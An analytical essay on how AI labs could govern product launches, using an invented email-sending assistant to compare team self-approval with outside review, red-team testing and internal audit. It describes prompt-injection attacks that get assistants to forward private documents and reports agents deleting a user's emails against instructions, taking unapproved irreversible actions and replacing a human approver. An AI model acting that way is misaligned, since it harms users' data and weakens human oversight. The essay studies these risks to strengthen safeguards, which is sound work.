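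Newer models are much more resistant to these attacks. The Decoder reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan. But 129 scenarios can't rule out a low success rate. Even if real attacks resembled the ones in the test, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.3%. If it were 0.1%, a test of that size would have an 88% chance of finding no successful attacks, and an attacker who emailed a million users could still take over about 1,000 assistants. Real attackers also look for methods that the testers didn't try.

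Some harms are also impossible to correct. A company that publishes wrong accounts can restate them, and shareholders can sue for their losses. But if a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the lab may not learn of its mistake until the attack, and an audit after launch would come too late to prevent it.

### What central reviewers can add

Supporters of team clearance have a good reply to this. Central reviewers read the same uncertain test results, can't predict attackers any better, and know the product less well, so giving them the decision doesn't make anyone surer that a launch is safe.

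The GPT-4o update partly supports this reply. The people who sensed a problem had spent a lot of time with the model, while the test scores and user ratings were misleading. A distant committee that saw only those results would probably have approved the update too.

But uncertainty also makes self-serving judgement easier. In the valuation experiments, agents who had read the same facts as everyone else still favoured their own side. A team deciding whether a 0.1% risk is acceptable, with only weak evidence for that figure, could do the same at least as easily. Reviewers who gain nothing from the launch are less likely to favour it, even if they know no more than the team. This is an inference from other fields, since nobody has run the experiment on AI labs.

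Central reviewers can also see what several teams are doing at once. Suppose one team lets an assistant open private files, another lets it read incoming email, and a third lets it send messages. Each change looks modest, but together they allow a stranger to trick the assistant by email into sending out a private file, even if each team was right about its own product.

There is a case for using both the team's knowledge and the reviewers'. The team can describe the change and rate its risks, and reviewers who have used the product can decide on any change above an agreed level of risk.

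### An assistant that sends email

Suppose a lab offers an assistant whose model passed a full review in March. At that time the assistant could read users' email and draft replies, but users had to send the replies themselves. In September the product team wants to let the assistant send them. The work takes one engineer a week.

Anthropic has added a similar feature to Claude. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude normally asks for approval before it sends an email. In Auto mode it can send without asking unless an automated check flags the email as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check "can miss risky actions". The invented lab plans the same two modes. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026) lists Claude's feature as a hazard but mentions no incidents.

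A group outside the product organisation screens the proposal first. It judges the change by what the assistant could newly do, not by the amount of code, which is too small to hold the team back. The assistant already reads text from strangers and can see private documents. With the new tool it could send those documents to anyone, and nobody can reliably take back an email that has arrived. The group therefore asks for a full assessment, even though the model passed in March.

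*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) proposes rules for this kind of screening. Labs should disclose any change to a system's tools, instructions or filters, update its documentation if its behaviour drifts beyond a set limit, and fully re-evaluate it if its capabilities or refusals change substantially. Under these rules, the lab would have to disclose the email tool, but it would need to do a full re-evaluation only if tests showed a large enough shift or somebody counted sending email as a new dangerous capability.

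*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots, is closer to what the screening group does. It recommends targeted tests for minor changes, but suggests that a change in a robot's physical authority may require re-evaluating the whole system.

The evidence must come from testers outside the team who attack the assistant by email with the sending tool switched on. A result from the coding environment is not enough. OpenAI took a similar approach with Operator, an agent that uses websites for people. The *Operator System Card* builds on the earlier safety work for GPT-4o, but assesses the new product separately because it could be manipulated by prompt injection or make mistakes that are hard to reverse.

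The testers also look for mistakes that can happen without an attacker, such as a reply to the wrong person. OpenClaw, another AI agent, ignored instructions and deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, according to Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox*. Of the agent failures classified in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 7.5% involved actions outside the scope of the task, and 4.2% involved consequential or hard-to-reverse actions that the agent took without asking. These percentages don't measure how often agents fail.

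Asking for approval helps only if users read what they approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue. The testers therefore put a wrong address in some drafts and count how many volunteers notice.

A limited release could reveal problems that the tests missed, but a small one is unlikely to reveal rare problems. Suppose one email in 100,000 discloses something private. If 1,000 users send ten emails each, the chance of even one disclosure is only about 10%. A 95% chance would take about 300,000 emails. A full launch with two million emails a day would produce about 20 disclosures daily, and the lab would learn only of those that somebody noticed and reported.

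The lab can partly solve this problem with "shadow" logging, which *From More to Better* describes as recording what a system would have done without showing users its output. With users' consent, the assistant could prepare 300,000 emails that never leave the lab, and testers could compare them with what the users sent. This would reveal many wrong addresses, but not how attackers will respond once the tool is public.

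**The decision.** Before the tests, the lab wrote down which findings would take the decision away from the team:

- an attack gets private information out
- volunteers miss more than one in ten of the wrong addresses
- the team can't switch the tool off within ten minutes in a drill
- a tester or a member of the team has a serious objection that nobody has resolved

The testers make 300 attacks. In automatic mode, six of them get the assistant to forward a private document. The volunteers catch nearly every wrong address at first, but miss a third of them after an hour. The decision therefore passes to an executive outside the product organisation. The executive allows the assistant to send with approval, and only to people the user has written to before, but holds back the automatic mode. If none of the four findings had come up, the team could have cleared the launch on its own. The review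 takes six weeks.

Under self-approval, the team screens the same launch itself. It skips the full assessment because the model passed in March and the change took only a week of engineering. Its members try the tool on their own inboxes for a few days, nobody attacks them, and both modes work well. They launch both in September. In November somebody discovers the attack. The lab removes the tool within ten minutes of hearing about it, but the attacker already has documents from several thousand inboxes.

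The difference depends partly on luck. If no attacker had found the weakness, self-approval would have given users a useful tool six weeks earlier. If the outside testers had missed the weakness too, the lab might have launched the automatic mode after their review and suffered the same attack.

### Conditions for delegating the decision

In the first version of the example, the lab delegated approval to its product team. Six conditions would make such delegation more trustworthy, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

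| Condition | Evidence from AI companies | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| People outside the team screen changes | None | Developers often fill in privacy labels wrongly; some authors of DPIAs ticked "no" without giving reasons |
| The lab sets a ceiling on delegated risk | Attack rates vary greatly with a model's access | The FAA delegated safety analyses of MCAS just before it certified the 737 MAX |
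| Others verify the safeguards | Anthropic's filter had a gap for 11 months; METR disagreed with Anthropic about its threshold | Auditors found most of the deficiencies in companies' financial controls |
| The lab plants faults to test reviewers | None | None, only the arithmetic of discriminating power |
| Staff can object safely, and to someone with the power to act | OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update despite testers' doubts | Some Boeing representatives feared the consequences of reporting pressure |
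| The lab can withdraw the permission | None | The FAA took back some of Boeing's authority |

The case for outside screening and withdrawal rests only on analogy. There is even less support for planting faults to test reviewers, although it is hard to see how else a lab could measure, before a real fault gets through, whether its reviewers catch anything. The evidence from AI companies is also thin, because it consists mostly of single cases. For example, Anthropic itself found the gap in its filter, so that case doesn't show that an outsider would have found it sooner.

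The ceiling should depend on what a model can reach and do as well as on how capable it is. *Update Opacity* (2026) discusses the EU's rule for high-risk systems that keep learning, under which the original assessment covers changes the provider defined in advance. A lab could similarly let teams add tools on their own if the tools only read public information, but not if they send data out, spend money or act without approval. It should assess permissions across the whole product, since several that are harmless alone can be dangerous together.

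Teams should always be free to reduce a model's access. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions on a Sunday night to fix a problem, and requiring a committee to review every change might have delayed the fix.

The permission also has to apply to a particular version of the system. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their models and found that none let outsiders confirm that the system in use was the one in the published safety tests. Only two of the companies had release notes that clearly marked changes affecting safety. One person did the scoring, although a co-author checked the evidence, and the study covers only what outsiders can see. A lab can check its own records, so it should be able to tell more easily whether the team has changed the model, its instructions or its filters since the last assessment.

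Verification requires people who actually make the judgement. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a case in which an engineer's AI agent took the engineer's place in an approval process. The process required a second person and formally had one, but that person was no longer making the decision. If a lab's staff use agents for most of their work, an approval could easily carry two people's signatures without either of them having made the judgement.

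Objections need a way to affect the launch decision. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's testers were afraid to speak about GPT-4o, but they had only a feeling to weigh against good test results, and the company went with the results. OpenAI has since promised to block launches based on such impressions even when the test results are good. This policy would have stopped the April update, but it will also stop some good updates.

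Withdrawing a team's permission works better if the lab decides beforehand what will trigger it. The FAA once took more than three years to end a designee's appointment. A lab could suspend permission automatically if the team launches something above the ceiling or fails to catch a planted fault, and restore it after a review. The lab also needs enough central reviewers to take the work back. If they never assess ordinary launches, they may lose the skill, as seems to have happened to some extent at the FAA.

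### Proposals for internal audit at AI labs

The screening group can't credibly judge its own work, so someone else has to check whether the lab keeps to these conditions. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2024) proposes giving this kind of job to internal auditors, who report to the board.

Some labs had promised to pause development if their safeguards fell short. Schuett's main argument is that, because a pause would be extremely expensive, the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough, and may follow the policy only superficially. Auditors could check for this by attending the meetings, interviewing staff and reading the documents. They could also ask why the lab ran some tests and not others.

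The auditors would also help the board, whose outside members work part-time and otherwise depend on executives for information. Whistleblowers could go to the auditors, who don't answer to management. Because the auditors work inside the company, an engineer could show them secret material without leaking it.

Schuett found no frontier developer that seemed, from public information, to have an internal audit function. Microsoft is at least a partial exception. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft's statement that its framework is subject to "independent internal audit", but finds it unclear whether the auditors test that the controls work or only check that staff follow the procedure.

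Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, work out what such auditors would do. They distinguish three levels of audit, which would cover different parts of the email launch:

| Level | What auditors might check | How fast the findings become outdated | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether the attack tests were good enough | Fast | High |
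| Surrounding systems | Whether the logs reveal a leak and the switch-off works | Moderately fast | Medium |
| Governance | Whether the right people decided, with the right information | Slowly | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements from labs. A lab may be tempted to choose the cheapest level of audit, but an audit that covers only governance can miss technical failures. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had documented its risks and procedures before its 2017 data breach but hadn't fixed a known weakness in its software.

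The most obvious objection is delay. Schuett notes that OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and that an audit that found flaws in that work could have added weeks or months. Gomez and colleagues estimate that even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks. According to the figures they cite, major models appeared about every 110 days, so one rapid review would take up roughly half of that interval.

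Auditors can't examine every deployment before launch, so the paper suggests yearly audits of governance, extra audits after incidents, and continuous automated checks on systems such as logs and access controls. Someone would also need to verify that the automated checks work.

Capture is harder to solve. Schuett accepts that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper, and recommends adding outside auditors. Gomez and colleagues prefer a head of audit inside the lab who answers to the board and brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. That makes the findings more believable to outsiders, but the lab still chooses and pays the specialists.

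Secrecy limits what any auditor can conclude. An auditor who sees only the policies can confirm that the lab has a rule for switching off the email tool, but needs the system's logs or a live test to find out whether the switch works. Giving that access creates a risk of leaks, and a leak of model weights or safeguard details could cause serious harm. To reduce the risk, Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms, time limits and different levels of access. OpenAI did something similar when it gave the evaluator Apollo Research limited, temporary access to its models' internal reasoning. If a lab refuses the access an auditor needs, Gomez and colleagues think the auditor should offer only limited assurance and explain why.

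A shortage of qualified auditors may be the most practical obstacle. Schuett sees few candidates who know both AI and internal audit, and suggests training some people from each field in the other. Labs could recruit from their own safety teams, but Gomez and colleagues warn that these recruits shouldn't audit controls they recently helped to design. A career auditor could check whether the screening group recorded its reasons for every decision, but would need help from someone experienced in attacking models to judge whether the 300 attacks on the email tool were the right ones to try.
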